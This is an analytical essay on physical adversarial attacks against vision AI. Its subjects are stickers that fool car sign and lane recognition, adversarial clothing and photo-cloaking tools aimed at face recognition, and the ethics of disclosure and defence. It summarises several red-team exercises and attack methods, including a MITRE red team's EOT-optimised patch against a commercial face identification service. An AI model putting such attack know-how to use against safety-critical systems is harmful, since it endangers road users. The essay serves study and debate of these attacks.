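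### Cheap copies and unattended machines

One reason to take the threat seriously is that adversarial stickers are cheap to print. UC Irvine (2025) presented its researchers' tests on production cars as proof of the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks. But most of the attacks in those tests failed, and developing one that works can take a lot of skilled labour.

Hamon and Junklewitz work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and have expertise in both AI and security. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for making patches for road signs, with full access to the target model. The GRAPHITE paper left out important settings and the published code contained faults, so they wrote their own version. In simulation, its patches worked in 75.37% of views, close to the 77.53% from the original code.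 The rate fell to 54.97% under a different set of simulated changes, and to between 7% and 18% when they combined a slightly crooked patch with errors in hue, brightness, saturation and perspective.

They then stuck printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory, where a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked. They could not find a reliable way to produce robust patches in the limited time they had. AI coding tools have since made the programming much easier, but an attacker still has to print the patch accurately and put it in the right place.

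Once a pattern works, though, its cost can be shared among everyone who uses it. If a pattern costs D to develop and m to print, and people make n copies, each copy costs

D/n + m

Suppose development costs $20,000 and each print costs $1. A single attacker pays $20,001, while 10,000 users who split the development cost pay $3 each. This saving depends on the pattern working for all of them. Attacks that transfer between models can work without inside access, but Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

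A low average success rate is less reassuring for an attack on a road sign than for an adversarial shirt, because many different cars pass the sign. Suppose 10,000 cars a day pass a junction and 1% of them are a model that stickers on the sign can fool. The stickers affect 100 cars a day, even though they fail on the other 9,900. The same error rate can do more harm as operators remove drivers from cars and guards from identity gates, because nobody is left to catch the errors.

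Two reviews of attacks on automated vehicles assess the danger differently. *SoK* (2024), which covers attacks on vehicle cameras, rates most physical attacks as low risk because they require special equipment, expertise or inside knowledge. It gives its highest risk rating to a few black-box attacks, two of which need only standard equipment and very little expertise. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* scores eight categories of attack published from 2017 to 2023 by how likely someone is to use them in practice. Printed images, patches and camouflage stickers score highest. This is compatible with the low ratings in *SoK*, because even the most likely of the eight categories can be rare.

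The likelihood also depends on who the enemies are. Raff and colleagues advise most companies to spend their money elsewhere, but make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models many other businesses use. They also expect the threat to grow, because fooling the model will eventually become the easiest method of attack left as companies block the others.

### Incidents, exercises and other kinds of fraud

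For a 2022 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese's group and doesn't report a new search.

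The AI Incident Database contains well-known physical attacks, but they are researchers' demonstrations. *Incident 159* concerns the 2019 experiments in which Tencent's security laboratory misled Tesla's lane recognition. Tesla questioned whether the attack was practical on real roads, and the database's editors later downgraded the entry from an incident to an "issue" because it no longer met their criteria. The database also includes a report on a test in which the security company McAfee altered a speed-limit sign.

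MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, catalogues attack techniques in its *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS). The July 2026 version has an entry for "Physical Countermeasures", which include patterned stickers and T-shirts, disguises, decoys and laser pointers. MITRE rates the maturity of this technique as "Demonstrated", but rates others, such as malicious software packages, as "Realized". This suggests that MITRE had no confirmed malicious use of the physical objects on file.

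PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces MITRE's record of a successful exercise by its own red team, a group that attacks systems to expose their weaknesses. The team targeted a commercial face identification service through a valid account. It used EOT to optimise a patch against a substitute model, then made a physical version that caused the service to identify a face as the wrong person. The exercise shows that such an attack can work on a commercial product, but not that criminals have used one.

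Other cases can look like physical attacks in a summary. MITRE describes losses of more than $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. According to Raff and colleagues, the thieves in this case, which took place in China, used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the identity check, then issued fraudulent invoices. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports an attack in which a company's red team used software to replace a phone's live camera feed. Neither case involved a printed pattern, and a patch finder probably wouldn't have stopped either one. A lifelike mask is also a different kind of attack, because it copies a face instead of exploiting a quirk of the model.

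How much an empty record proves depends on how many attacks would ever reach it. Suppose each attack has a chance q of being noticed, correctly explained and publicly reported. The chance that N attacks leave no trace in the record is

(1 − q)^N

If each attack has a 50% chance of being recorded, the chance that five attacks all go unrecorded is 3%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that a hundred attacks all go unrecorded is 37%.

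The value of q is probably much higher for sabotage than for dodging. Investigators of a crash at a junction can inspect the sign, and the stickers may still be on it. Someone who walks past a camera undetected leaves no entry in the log, and the operator has no reason to look for one. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore fair evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks on road signs, but very weak evidence against the use of patterned clothing by thieves or protesters.

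Some known cases may also stay private. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) set up a scheme for trusted members to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The 2022 search also doesn't cover anything that has happened since. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about their own slogan. In their slides, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in response to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

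### For and against publishing a working attack

The usual argument for publishing attacks is that someone will find the weakness anyway, and the public is safer if the people who can fix it know first. The history of defences supports this, since Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Without published attacks, people deploying vision systems might have relied on some of them.

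Publication also lets outsiders check what a manufacturer or police force claims about its system. Shepherd complains in *Three Paper Thursday* that the team behind the first stop-sign stickers changed its training data without explaining exactly how, which makes the results hard to verify. Lu's group could test the stickers on standard detectors because the original team supplied its pictures and videos. Their tests made the threat look smaller, so openness can correct exaggerated fears as well as false confidence.

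MITRE, however, warns in ATLAS that papers often describe a method in enough detail for an adversary to use it. The danger is greater if deployers are slow to respond. A software company can often remove an ordinary bug with an update, but retraining a vision model may stop only one adversarial pattern. A camera on a wall may also run the same software for years.

Hamon and Junklewitz's experience supports both sides. They conclude that the missing details and faulty code lower the threat for now, since criminals would meet the same obstacles. But those obstacles also delayed their own attempt to assess the risk for a public body. Apruzzese and colleagues found released code for only half of the papers they reviewed. They want more of it released, partly so that others can find and correct mistakes.

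Researchers can release some parts of an attack and withhold others. Anyone deploying a vision system can get most of what they need to judge the risk from the method and its measured success rates. Releasing the code helps other laboratories repeat the test, but it also saves attackers work. A printable file of the pattern helps people without expertise the most, while a competent laboratory can usually compute its own pattern. Laboratories that need the exact pattern to repeat a physical test can ask for it. Withholding the file therefore seems to have little downside, though it protects less as new patterns become easier to compute.

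### Telling the vendor first

Security researchers commonly warn a vendor before they publish, to give it time to respond. Raff and colleagues list three AI cases in which outsiders did this and the vendor acted. The cases involved Cylance's malware detector, Proofpoint's spam filter, and a face recognition company that had left its code and training data exposed online. None involved a printed pattern, but the researchers who tested production cars set a precedent for physical attacks by informing the manufacturers.

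Transferability makes it harder to warn everyone affected than with an ordinary bug, because an adversarial patch computed on a public detector may work on products from companies the researchers have never heard of. Vendors also have an interest in calling an attack impractical, as Tesla did, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are right. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that companies pay rewards for reported weaknesses and publish outlines of how their systems fit together, so that researchers can test something closer to the real product. MITRE makes a similar case for red teams, which can show vendors where their systems fail.

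Warning a vendor privately about a fault is based on the assumption that fixing it benefits everyone. This is plausible for a car that misses stop signs. But if a police camera fails to detect people in a certain shirt, warning the vendor helps the police and may take away the wearers' protection before they know they had it.

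## Whether evasion tools protect the people who use them

It is unclear how much protection those wearers had in the first place. Researchers have tested most evasion tools (the objects and programs people use to avoid detection or recognition) on only a handful of volunteers. Shoppers can find out very little about which cameras a garment will fool.

### Small tests and serious consequences

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on wearable attacks, with particular attention to those the press had covered widely. The review excluded the digital experiments and examined how each team had tested its object on people.

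| Object | People in the physical test | Details given about them |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch (Thys and colleagues) | Not stated | None |
| Cap with infrared lights | 1 | None |
| Sweatshirt (Wu and colleagues) | 1 | None |
| Printed glasses (Sharif and colleagues) | 3 | Age, gender, race |
| T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | 5 | Gender |
| Glasses from a data-poisoning study | 5 | None |
| Hat sticker (Komkov and Petiushko) | 10 | Age, gender |

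None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or ethics board approval. Only the paper on the infrared cap considered harm to participants, and it cited the medical risk as the reason for recruiting so few. When a paper didn't identify its participants, Albert and colleagues asked the researchers, who had often tested the object on themselves, friends or colleagues.

Even perfect results from such small groups leave a lot of doubt. If a tool works on all n people who try it, the share of people it fails could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

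1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 95% for one person, 45% for five and 26% for ten. The formula also assumes that the researchers picked people at random, but a few colleagues from one laboratory may differ little in build, age or skin colour. That is a problem because the hat described earlier, which lit up the wearer's face, hid white participants much better than black ones. Albert and colleagues want tests to include people of different heights, weights and mobility, especially people from the most heavily watched groups.

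Wu's sweatshirt had been physically tested on one person when it inspired a long article in the New Yorker. Albert and colleagues accept that the press often exaggerates, but several of them had already heard from campaigners who wanted to use evasion tools in dangerous situations.

An attacker whose sticker fails to fool a car loses only a cheap print, but someone whose hoodie fails to prevent recognition at a demonstration may go to prison if her country arrests protesters. The camera gives no sign that it has recognised someone, so she may not find out that the hoodie failed until the police confront her.

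A tool can also increase the danger by encouraging people to take more risks. Suppose an activist goes to two demonstrations a year and has a 10% chance of being identified at each, for an average of 0.2 identifications a year. A hoodie halves the risk to 5%, but because she trusts it, she goes to six demonstrations a year, and the average rises to 0.3.

People who use evasion tools also risk being mistaken for someone else, and Petrelli's experiments suggest that disguises make this more common. A false match can lead to police action. In February 2024, according to a student blog at the University of Glasgow, police officers asked Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who campaigns against knife crime, for his fingerprints after face recognition wrongly flagged him.

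### Whether testing has improved

Some later teams have tested more people, but small groups are still common. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their face paint on 20 people in 2026, while Zhang and colleagues filmed only two people in their printed outfit in 2025.

Petrelli and colleagues came closest to what Albert's team had asked for. A university ethics committee approved their plan, and all 39 participants signed a consent form that let them refuse any disguise. One declined to wear the snoods, and three did not let the researchers publish pictures of their faces. To protect participants' privacy, the team did not send the videos to commercial face recognition services, so the results cover only open-source software.

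The larger group revealed differences that a test on one or two people would miss. Even without a disguise, one white man was eight times harder to identify than the easiest white woman. The choice of software, which a wearer has no way to know, mattered just as much. When eight black participants wore the snood with lines, one recent model analyzing the videos identified none of them correctly, while another identified 62% from the same videos.

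Comfort was another problem. In early trials on the researchers, glasses with ultraviolet lights worked very well, but they were bulky and trailed wires. The team built neater glasses for the participants that gave off visible light, but these protected them much less than the early trials had suggested.

### Clothes on sale in 2026

Cap_able designs its knitwear to make a detector label the wearer a dog, zebra or giraffe. The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* reports that the company developed its patterns on the open-source YOLOv7. The company cannot test them on the private software of firms such as Clearview AI, whose face search police use.

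Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported in 2023 that the face recognition company NtechLab could still recognise people in Cap_able's clothes. This is plausible because a sweater leaves the face bare, but NtechLab has an obvious interest in saying so.

Urban Privacy's T-shirts carry printed false faces. Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* describes an earlier pattern of this kind, HyperFace, which was meant to give the software too many faces instead of hiding the real one. But if a camera detects twenty printed faces and the wearer's own, the system can compare all 21 with its database, and the real one will still match. The print helps only if the software limits how many faces it processes, or if false alerts overwhelm the operator. Ynet's *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* describes the new adversarial fashion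 as combining shapes, colours and repeating motifs to exploit weaknesses in the software. A buyer can't tell from that description which software a particular shirt can fool.

Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests for his project noRecognition and is selling T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters in runs of 50, each with its own pattern. TechSpot, relaying a TechCrunch report from August 2026, writes that the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms Swearingen tested. Defeating them all took different patterns, though, and a wearer can't change a garment's print for every camera. Swearingen told Fast Company that he was still looking for a pattern that works on many models at once.

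According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project's best score against a person detector extracted from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. The project reached 90% against YOLOv5. It had full access to the models and simulated both the printing and the filming. It counted a person as missed if the detector's confidence was below 0.25, so an operator who set a lower threshold might detect some of those people.

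The project also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size (hamradio.my, *DarkCogswell*, 2026). This control is useful because a plain grey patch produced more than half of the effect in one of Wu's tests. But the 61.7% includes any misses that a black garment would also have caused.

The project's only public physical test used a car. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, a patterned 2009 Toyota Yaris drove past a camera made by Flock, which supplies police forces with number-plate readers. Swearingen reported that the camera recorded the car but raised no alert. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the test involved a single camera, with no independent audit or published logs, and that the car wrap was a demonstration, not a product on sale. Car panels are also much larger than a hoodie and don't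 crease, so the result is weak evidence that the clothes work.

The table sets out what each claim covers. A dash means that the detail is unknown.

| Product | Claim | Model | Camera | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap_able knitwear | Wearer missed or labelled an animal | YOLO | – | – |
| Urban Privacy T-shirts | Confuse face recognition | – | – | – |
| noRecognition clothing | Wearer missed in 61.7% of trials | Detector extracted from a real camera | Simulated | – |
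| noRecognition car wrap | No alert in one test | Flock's software | One Flock camera | – |

The unknown distances are a serious gap because a print's size in the image depends on how far it is from the camera. At 50 metres, a camera with a 90° lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of 100 metres. A print half a metre wide then spans about 10 pixels, or about 3 if the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide before analysing it. At 5 metres, the print would span 96 pixels, or 32 after shrinking.

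The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* independently tested some other brands. Its reviewer walked past an off-the-shelf AI camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. All the garments from Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing prevented detection. Reflectacles, a brand of infrared-blocking glasses, did not prevent the camera's "human detected" alert but stopped an iPhone from recognising the reviewer. The test involved one wearer and one consumer camera, so it shows that such clothes can work but gives little evidence of how often they do.

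In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. He also warns that even a tested garment may stop working when the recognition software changes.

### The disadvantage of moving first

Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter photographs before the owner posts them online, show how an update can undo protection. Fawkes was released in July 2020 and LowKey in January 2021. According to *Oriole* (2021), Fawkes makes changes that people can't see but that greatly alter the numbers a network computes from the picture. If a company puts these altered pictures in its database, an ordinary street photograph of the same person should not match them.

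In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both programs on photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, one at a time, they altered all the database pictures of that person, then measured how often the software misidentified unaltered pictures of the same person. The programs worked well against an older model called WebFace, raising the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

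The researchers then showed that a company could defeat Fawkes and LowKey. Anyone can download Fawkes or use LowKey online, so the company can alter pictures of other people and train its model to compute similar numbers for the altered and original versions. The trained model made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else.

A company can also simply wait for better models:

| Program | Models it fooled | Models that defeated it |
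|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, which it was designed against | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Several standard face models | MagFace (March 2021) and a model based on CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard face models, including MagFace | The model based on CLIP |

CLIP is a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month that LowKey came out. The researchers adapted it to faces, and neither CLIP nor MagFace was designed to resist these programs.

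People who had used version 0.3 of Fawkes could not fix the problem by switching to version 1.0. Version 1.0 gave a model called Celeb1M an error rate of 100%, but this fell to 6% if half of the person's pictures had been altered with version 0.3. The recognition software looks for the single closest picture in its database, so a few badly protected pictures can expose a person even if the rest are well protected. Even one unaltered picture greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unaltered pictures online.

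These tests used tidy collections of celebrity pictures and only one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the central problem remains either way, because the company can keep trying new models on a picture it has copied, and the picture's owner can't change that copy. *LowKey* (2021) warns that its program does not protect everyone all the time and that specially designed systems may get around it.

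Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think clothing and glasses put the evader in a better position, because the operator has to choose a model first and the evader can then adapt to it. This is true of live alerts if the evader can find out which model is running, but not of stored video, where the pattern on a hoodie is as fixed as an altered photograph. When Petrelli's team ran newer software on their old videos, it recognised far more of the people in snoods and goggles.

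How long the operator keeps the video therefore matters a great deal. If there is a chance h each month that the operator gets software able to defeat the pattern, the chance that the wearer is still protected after T months is

(1 − h)^T

For h = 3%, this is 97% if the operator deletes the video after a month and 48% if they keep it for two years.

### Ten cameras in a row

Even without new software, someone crossing a city may have to fool many cameras. If a tool works at each camera with probability s, and success at one doesn't affect the next, its chance of working at all n cameras is s^n. For a tool that works 90% of the time, the chance at ten cameras is

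0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

| Success at each camera | All of 5 cameras | All of 10 cameras | All of 50 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 61.7% | 9% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |

The last row uses noRecognition's best score against the detector from a real camera. That score probably overstates the garment's protection, because it is based on separate simulated trials, while a real camera films someone for several seconds and has many chances to detect them. Zhou and colleagues' best outfit kept its wearer hidden for the whole clip in only 39.6% of video clips. If each camera recorded one such clip, the chance of passing ten cameras undetected would be about 1 in 10,000.

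Cameras are unlikely to be independent, however. Ten cameras in one network may run the same software, so a pattern that fools one will often fool the others. If it always fools either all ten or none, a tool with a 90% success rate at each camera has a 90% chance of getting the wearer past all of them. But an average of 90% could also mean that the tool always works at nine cameras and always fails at the tenth, perhaps because that one is at eye level, which leaves the wearer no chance of getting past all ten. An average success rate of 90% is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90% for the whole walk, and the 35% figure assumes that the cameras are independent.

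A single failure of an evasion tool also matters more in some systems than in others. Detecting the wearer once reveals very little if the system only counts people. But if one camera gets a clear view of her face and the system matches it, the operator may be able to trace the rest of her route. Modern systems can follow people from camera to camera and search large amounts of footage, according to the Guardian, as quoted in The Week.

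### Other ways to be noticed

A pattern that confuses software may attract people's attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that adversarial patches are hard to use in real settings partly because they are conspicuous. It proposes clothes with heat-sensitive dyes and small heaters, so that the pattern appears only when the wearer wants it. Someone who needs to avoid both guards and cameras may do better with ordinary clothes, and 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that people may already own the most effective gear.

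Software can look for the pattern too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found 99.8% of the pictures altered with Fawkes or LowKey, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged had been altered. They warn that the police might target people for trying to hide. Finding a print on creased cloth in a crowd is harder, but the patch finders described earlier could be adapted to do it.

Such a flag reveals less when more people wear adversarial clothes. If five of 10,000 marchers wear them, an operator who searches for the prints has only five people left to examine, but if 5,000 do, the search is almost useless. Giving every customer a different pattern, as noRecognition does, makes it harder for camera companies to train against any one pattern. It also makes each garment distinctive, so anyone who recognises the same print in two recordings can link them without seeing a face.

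Hiding the face or body leaves other clues. Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. Petrelli and colleagues suggest it might work better than face recognition with high or badly lit cameras, because it needs neither a visible face nor a sharp picture. A phone that is switched on connects to nearby masts, which gives the network operator a record of roughly where it has been. Flock's cameras record a car's make, model, colour and any damage as well as its number plate. Even if a pattern on a car makes the software miss it, the pattern makes the car easy to find for a person looking through the video.

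### The case for imperfect protection

Partial protection may be enough for most people who dislike being watched, since they are not fugitives. A shopper who wants to appear in fewer customer databases benefits each time a camera misses her and loses little when one detects her. If the software never detects a person or car, an operator can't find them later with an ordinary search of the database. Someone who would have gone to a demonstration anyway is also better off with a tool that sometimes works, as long as it doesn't draw attention or make her careless.

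Evasion tools might also make mass surveillance more expensive, since it is cheap only when it is automated and staff would have to identify the people the software misses. Suppose 100,000 people pass a station's cameras each day, 1% of them wear something that prevents the software from identifying them, and a member of staff needs a minute to identify each of those 1,000 people from the video. Identifying them all would take almost 17 hours of work a day. If only 50 people wore such clothes, it would take 50 minutes.

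An operator can respond with better software, which deals with all the wearers at once. For faces, this could take little extra computation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate model with a more robust one, which they used only when the first was unsure. On ordinary pictures, the combination was at least as accurate as the first model alone, and fewer than 2% of those pictures needed both models. Swearingen tries to delay such updates by keeping the strongest patterns off the internet, but a camera company could buy a hoodie and study it. The delay may still help wearers where old cameras go years without an update.

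Evasion tools can serve as protest even if they fail to evade surveillance. Bell, a critic quoted by Schneier, says that "none of these products are tried and tested", but values them as a visible sign of resistance. Members of Dazzle Club, an art project, walked through London with painted faces and told Freethink that they wanted to start conversations about surveillance. Weckert's *Digital Camouflage* (2026) presents a patterned garment as a response to new cameras in Berlin that sort passers-by into "normal" and "suspicious".

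For this purpose, being conspicuous is an advantage, and it doesn't matter if the camera recognises the wearer, as long as she expected it to. Makers could help by stating on the label which software they tested the garment on, at what distance and when.

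## The conflict between securing a system and letting people avoid it

If a garment's label named the software it can fool, the software's vendor would learn what to fix. The same fix can help a car detect pedestrians and help a street camera detect people who are trying to avoid it. Albert and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defences therefore have political effects, whether or not their developers intend them.

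### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with an imbalance of power. Employers, landlords and police forces install face recognition, and the people subjected to it usually have no say. When the paper appeared in 2020, people who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI's face search had to send the company a photo of their government ID. Some people who can't opt out will try to fool the system instead, and they may have good reasons.

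A defence that helps the model recognise masked faces exposes protesters as well as bank robbers, because the model can't distinguish between them. If the protesters then find a better disguise, the deployer may respond with a better defence, and eventually with a method of identification that is harder to escape. Albert and colleagues conclude that anyone who works on defences should ask who will use them. They criticise DARPA, the US military's research agency, for demanding machine learning "incapable of being deceived" without saying who might want to deceive it.

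The same conflict arises with attacks that extract information from a model. In one such attack, called membership inference, an outsider tests how a company's model responds to a photograph, and can sometimes work out whether the company trained the model on it. A defence against membership inference protects the people in the training data from snoopers, but also makes it harder for those people to gather evidence for a lawsuit against the company.

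### Whom a defence stops

A facial recognition model can't distinguish robbers from protesters by their motives, but whoever deploys it can choose whom to search for. London's Metropolitan Police compiles a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each operation and deletes it straight afterwards, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. A protester who isn't on the list should not trigger an alert, however well the software recognises faces. But she has to trust the police to leave her off it, and she has no such protection from a system that keeps a record of everyone who passes.

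A defence also does not stop everyone equally. PBCAT, the adversarial training method described earlier, resisted a patch made for an ordinary detector better than one computed for the defended detector itself. Someone in a shop-bought hoodie has the first kind of patch, while an attacker with a copy of the detector and the skill to use it can make the second. The defence may therefore stop amateurs, including most protesters, more reliably than it stops a capable criminal or a foreign government, which would make the worry about protesters more serious.

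Some people who develop defences acknowledge this conflict. The ethics statement in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) warns that the method could strengthen autonomous weapons or unauthorised surveillance. It suggests that several small patches, spread sparsely over the image, would make certification harder. People could use such patches to avoid being detected by a camera, but a saboteur could also use them to attack a car's vision system.

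### Whether evasion leads to more invasive surveillance

Albert and colleagues imagine a state that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest to show how the contest might escalate. The table describes their scenario, with an assessment of each response.

| What the protesters do | How the state responds | How realistic the response is |
|---|---|---|
| Cover their faces with masks | Uses software that recognises partly hidden faces | Realistic: newer models already recognise more partly covered faces |
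| Wear adversarial clothing | Installs defences from a free toolkit released by the technology company Baidu | Possible, but often unnecessary, because clothing usually leaves the face visible |
| Wear 3D-printed adversarial glasses | Switches to iris scans or gait recognition | Mixed: cameras can record a walk from a distance, but an iris scan normally needs a close view |

Albert and colleagues call the scenario "not-so-hypothetical", but they admit that it may seem far-fetched and don't name a deployer that has gone through these rounds. Protesters in Hong Kong used lasers to disable face recognition, according to *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), but this doesn't show that a state chose a more invasive technology in response.

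Such a decision would be hard to observe from outside. Wenger and colleagues point out that people who develop evasion tools can't find out whether or how face recognition companies are adapting to those tools. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that escalation doesn't happen.

Surveillance can also expand for reasons unrelated to evasion. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police moved face recognition cameras from vans to lampposts because this freed the vans and let officers monitor the pictures remotely. Gait recognition might likewise spread for its practical advantages. To confirm that evasion led to an expansion, someone would have to show that the deployer would not have made the change without it.

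Escalation also depends on how many people evade the system. The Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests in six months. If 1% of the wanted people who would otherwise have been arrested had worn a disguise that worked, the police would have missed about two arrests in addition to the 173 they made, too few to justify buying a new system. If 30% had done so, the police would have missed about 74. Escalation therefore seems unlikely while evasion tools are rare and unreliable, and more plausible if they become common and effective.

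### What researchers write about robustness

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) used these statements in *Adversarial for Good?* to study what researchers who work on attacks and defences value. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "attack" and "poison", found 154 papers, and kept the 91 that dealt with attempts to interfere with a model.

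Of these, 88 contained an impact statement. All four researchers read the 16 papers that the conference had singled out as spotlights, and two of them read each of the others. They discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They looked for two assumptions in particular:

| Assumption | Statements that made it | Statements that did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
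| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The eight statements in the second row explicitly rejected the idea that attackers are bad and defenders good. Albert and colleagues conclude that most of the researchers hold both assumptions. The figures support the conclusion about robustness, which 70% of the statements treated as good in itself. But only 43% cast attackers as bad and defenders as good. Those statements form a majority, 38 out of 46, only if one excludes the 42 that gave no clear indication.

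Writing an impact statement also differs from answering a survey about one's beliefs, because the conference required the statements and the researchers wanted reviewers to accept their papers. Of the 88 statements, 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Only 36 gave a specific example of how someone might use the work, most often in self-driving cars or health care. A researcher who praises robustness while thinking about cars may have no settled view about police cameras. When a paper has several authors, its statement may not reflect every author's view.

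The readers had their own views on the subject. Two of the four had helped write *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and a third had worked on tools for resisting automated systems. They took the two assumptions from the spotlight papers, then counted how often those assumptions appeared in a set that included the same papers. They don't report how often they disagreed before their discussions, so it is hard to judge whether other readers would have reached the same totals.

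The statements are better evidence of what researchers think is worth mentioning when asked about society. Of the 88, 45 discussed some negative effect. The most common, in 23 statements, was a security risk, usually that someone might misuse a published attack. Only 13 mentioned other harms to society. Readers of the rest would not have learned that a defence might also help a harmful system, though the researchers may have believed it.

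The military helped fund 32 of the 91 papers, and Albert and colleagues suggest this may influence the field's priorities. But funding doesn't determine the direction of research, since DARPA's programme for protecting machine learning against deception also helped pay for Wenger and colleagues' review of tools that people can use against face recognition.

Later papers still often treat robustness simply as a benefit. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls the concerns behind such research "uncontroversial", and *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) expects its findings to have a positive impact on society. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) cites *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, but its impact statement covers only expected benefits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*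 (2026) names stronger attacks as its main ethical risk. These individual examples can't show whether attitudes have changed since 2020.

### Tools built from the subject's side

Other researchers start from the people a system affects. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes "protective optimization technologies", which let people outside a system change its inputs to reduce, shift or expose the harm it does, without needing the cooperation of the company that runs it. Its examples include the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues, and Uber drivers who switched off the app at the same time to push up fares.

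They argue that making a system fairer isn't always enough. A face recognition system could work equally well on every skin colour and still take away everyone's privacy. The designer of a protective tool therefore looks for changed inputs x′ that

minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B(θ\*), where θ\* = the θ that maximises U(x′, θ)

Here x is what the system would normally receive, and C is the cost of changing it. The operator sets the system's parameters, θ, to maximise U, the operator's own benefit. B is the benefit to the people the tool is meant to protect. For printed glasses, C includes the price and the awkwardness of wearing them, and B is the privacy gained. The formula also allows for the operator adjusting the system once the inputs change, which most tests of adversarial clothing leave out.

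Kulynych and colleagues tried the approach on traffic in Leonia, a small town near a bridge into New York. The navigation app Waze sends drivers through Leonia when the highway is slow. In their simulation, this began once highway traffic slowed to about 31 mph. By making selected streets up to 75% slower to drive through, the town could keep these drivers away until highway traffic slowed to 19 mph. Drivers kept out of Leonia would probably go through some other town.

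A second simulation concerned a bank that wrongly refused loans to people with little money in their accounts. Volunteers took out ten carefully chosen loans and repaid them, which changed the data the bank used to train its model. The retrained model wrongly refused nine fewer people in the disadvantaged group, but it also approved more loans that borrowers would fail to repay. In both cases the tool protected one group but did some harm to others, as a disguise does if it makes the software identify the wearer as another person.

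Kulynych and colleagues also warn that in an arms race, whoever has the most knowledge and money will probably have the most effective tools. That could leave the people who most need protection worse off.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys five kinds of protective method: programs that hide faces from recognition, alterations that spoil pictures as training data, protection against AI image editing, puzzles that keep bots off websites, and hidden marks that help prove where a picture came from. Wearable tools are a small part of this work. Only three of the 43 face and privacy methods in the survey's table are physical, and most of the others alter a picture before its owner posts it.

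The survey calls the person who alters a picture the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary", the reverse of the usual terms. A white-box test, which assumes access to the system under attack, is the worst case for someone studying a defence but the easy case for someone who wants protection, because she will rarely have that access. A successful white-box attack may therefore alarm a carmaker but offer little reassurance to someone wearing a hoodie designed to evade detection.

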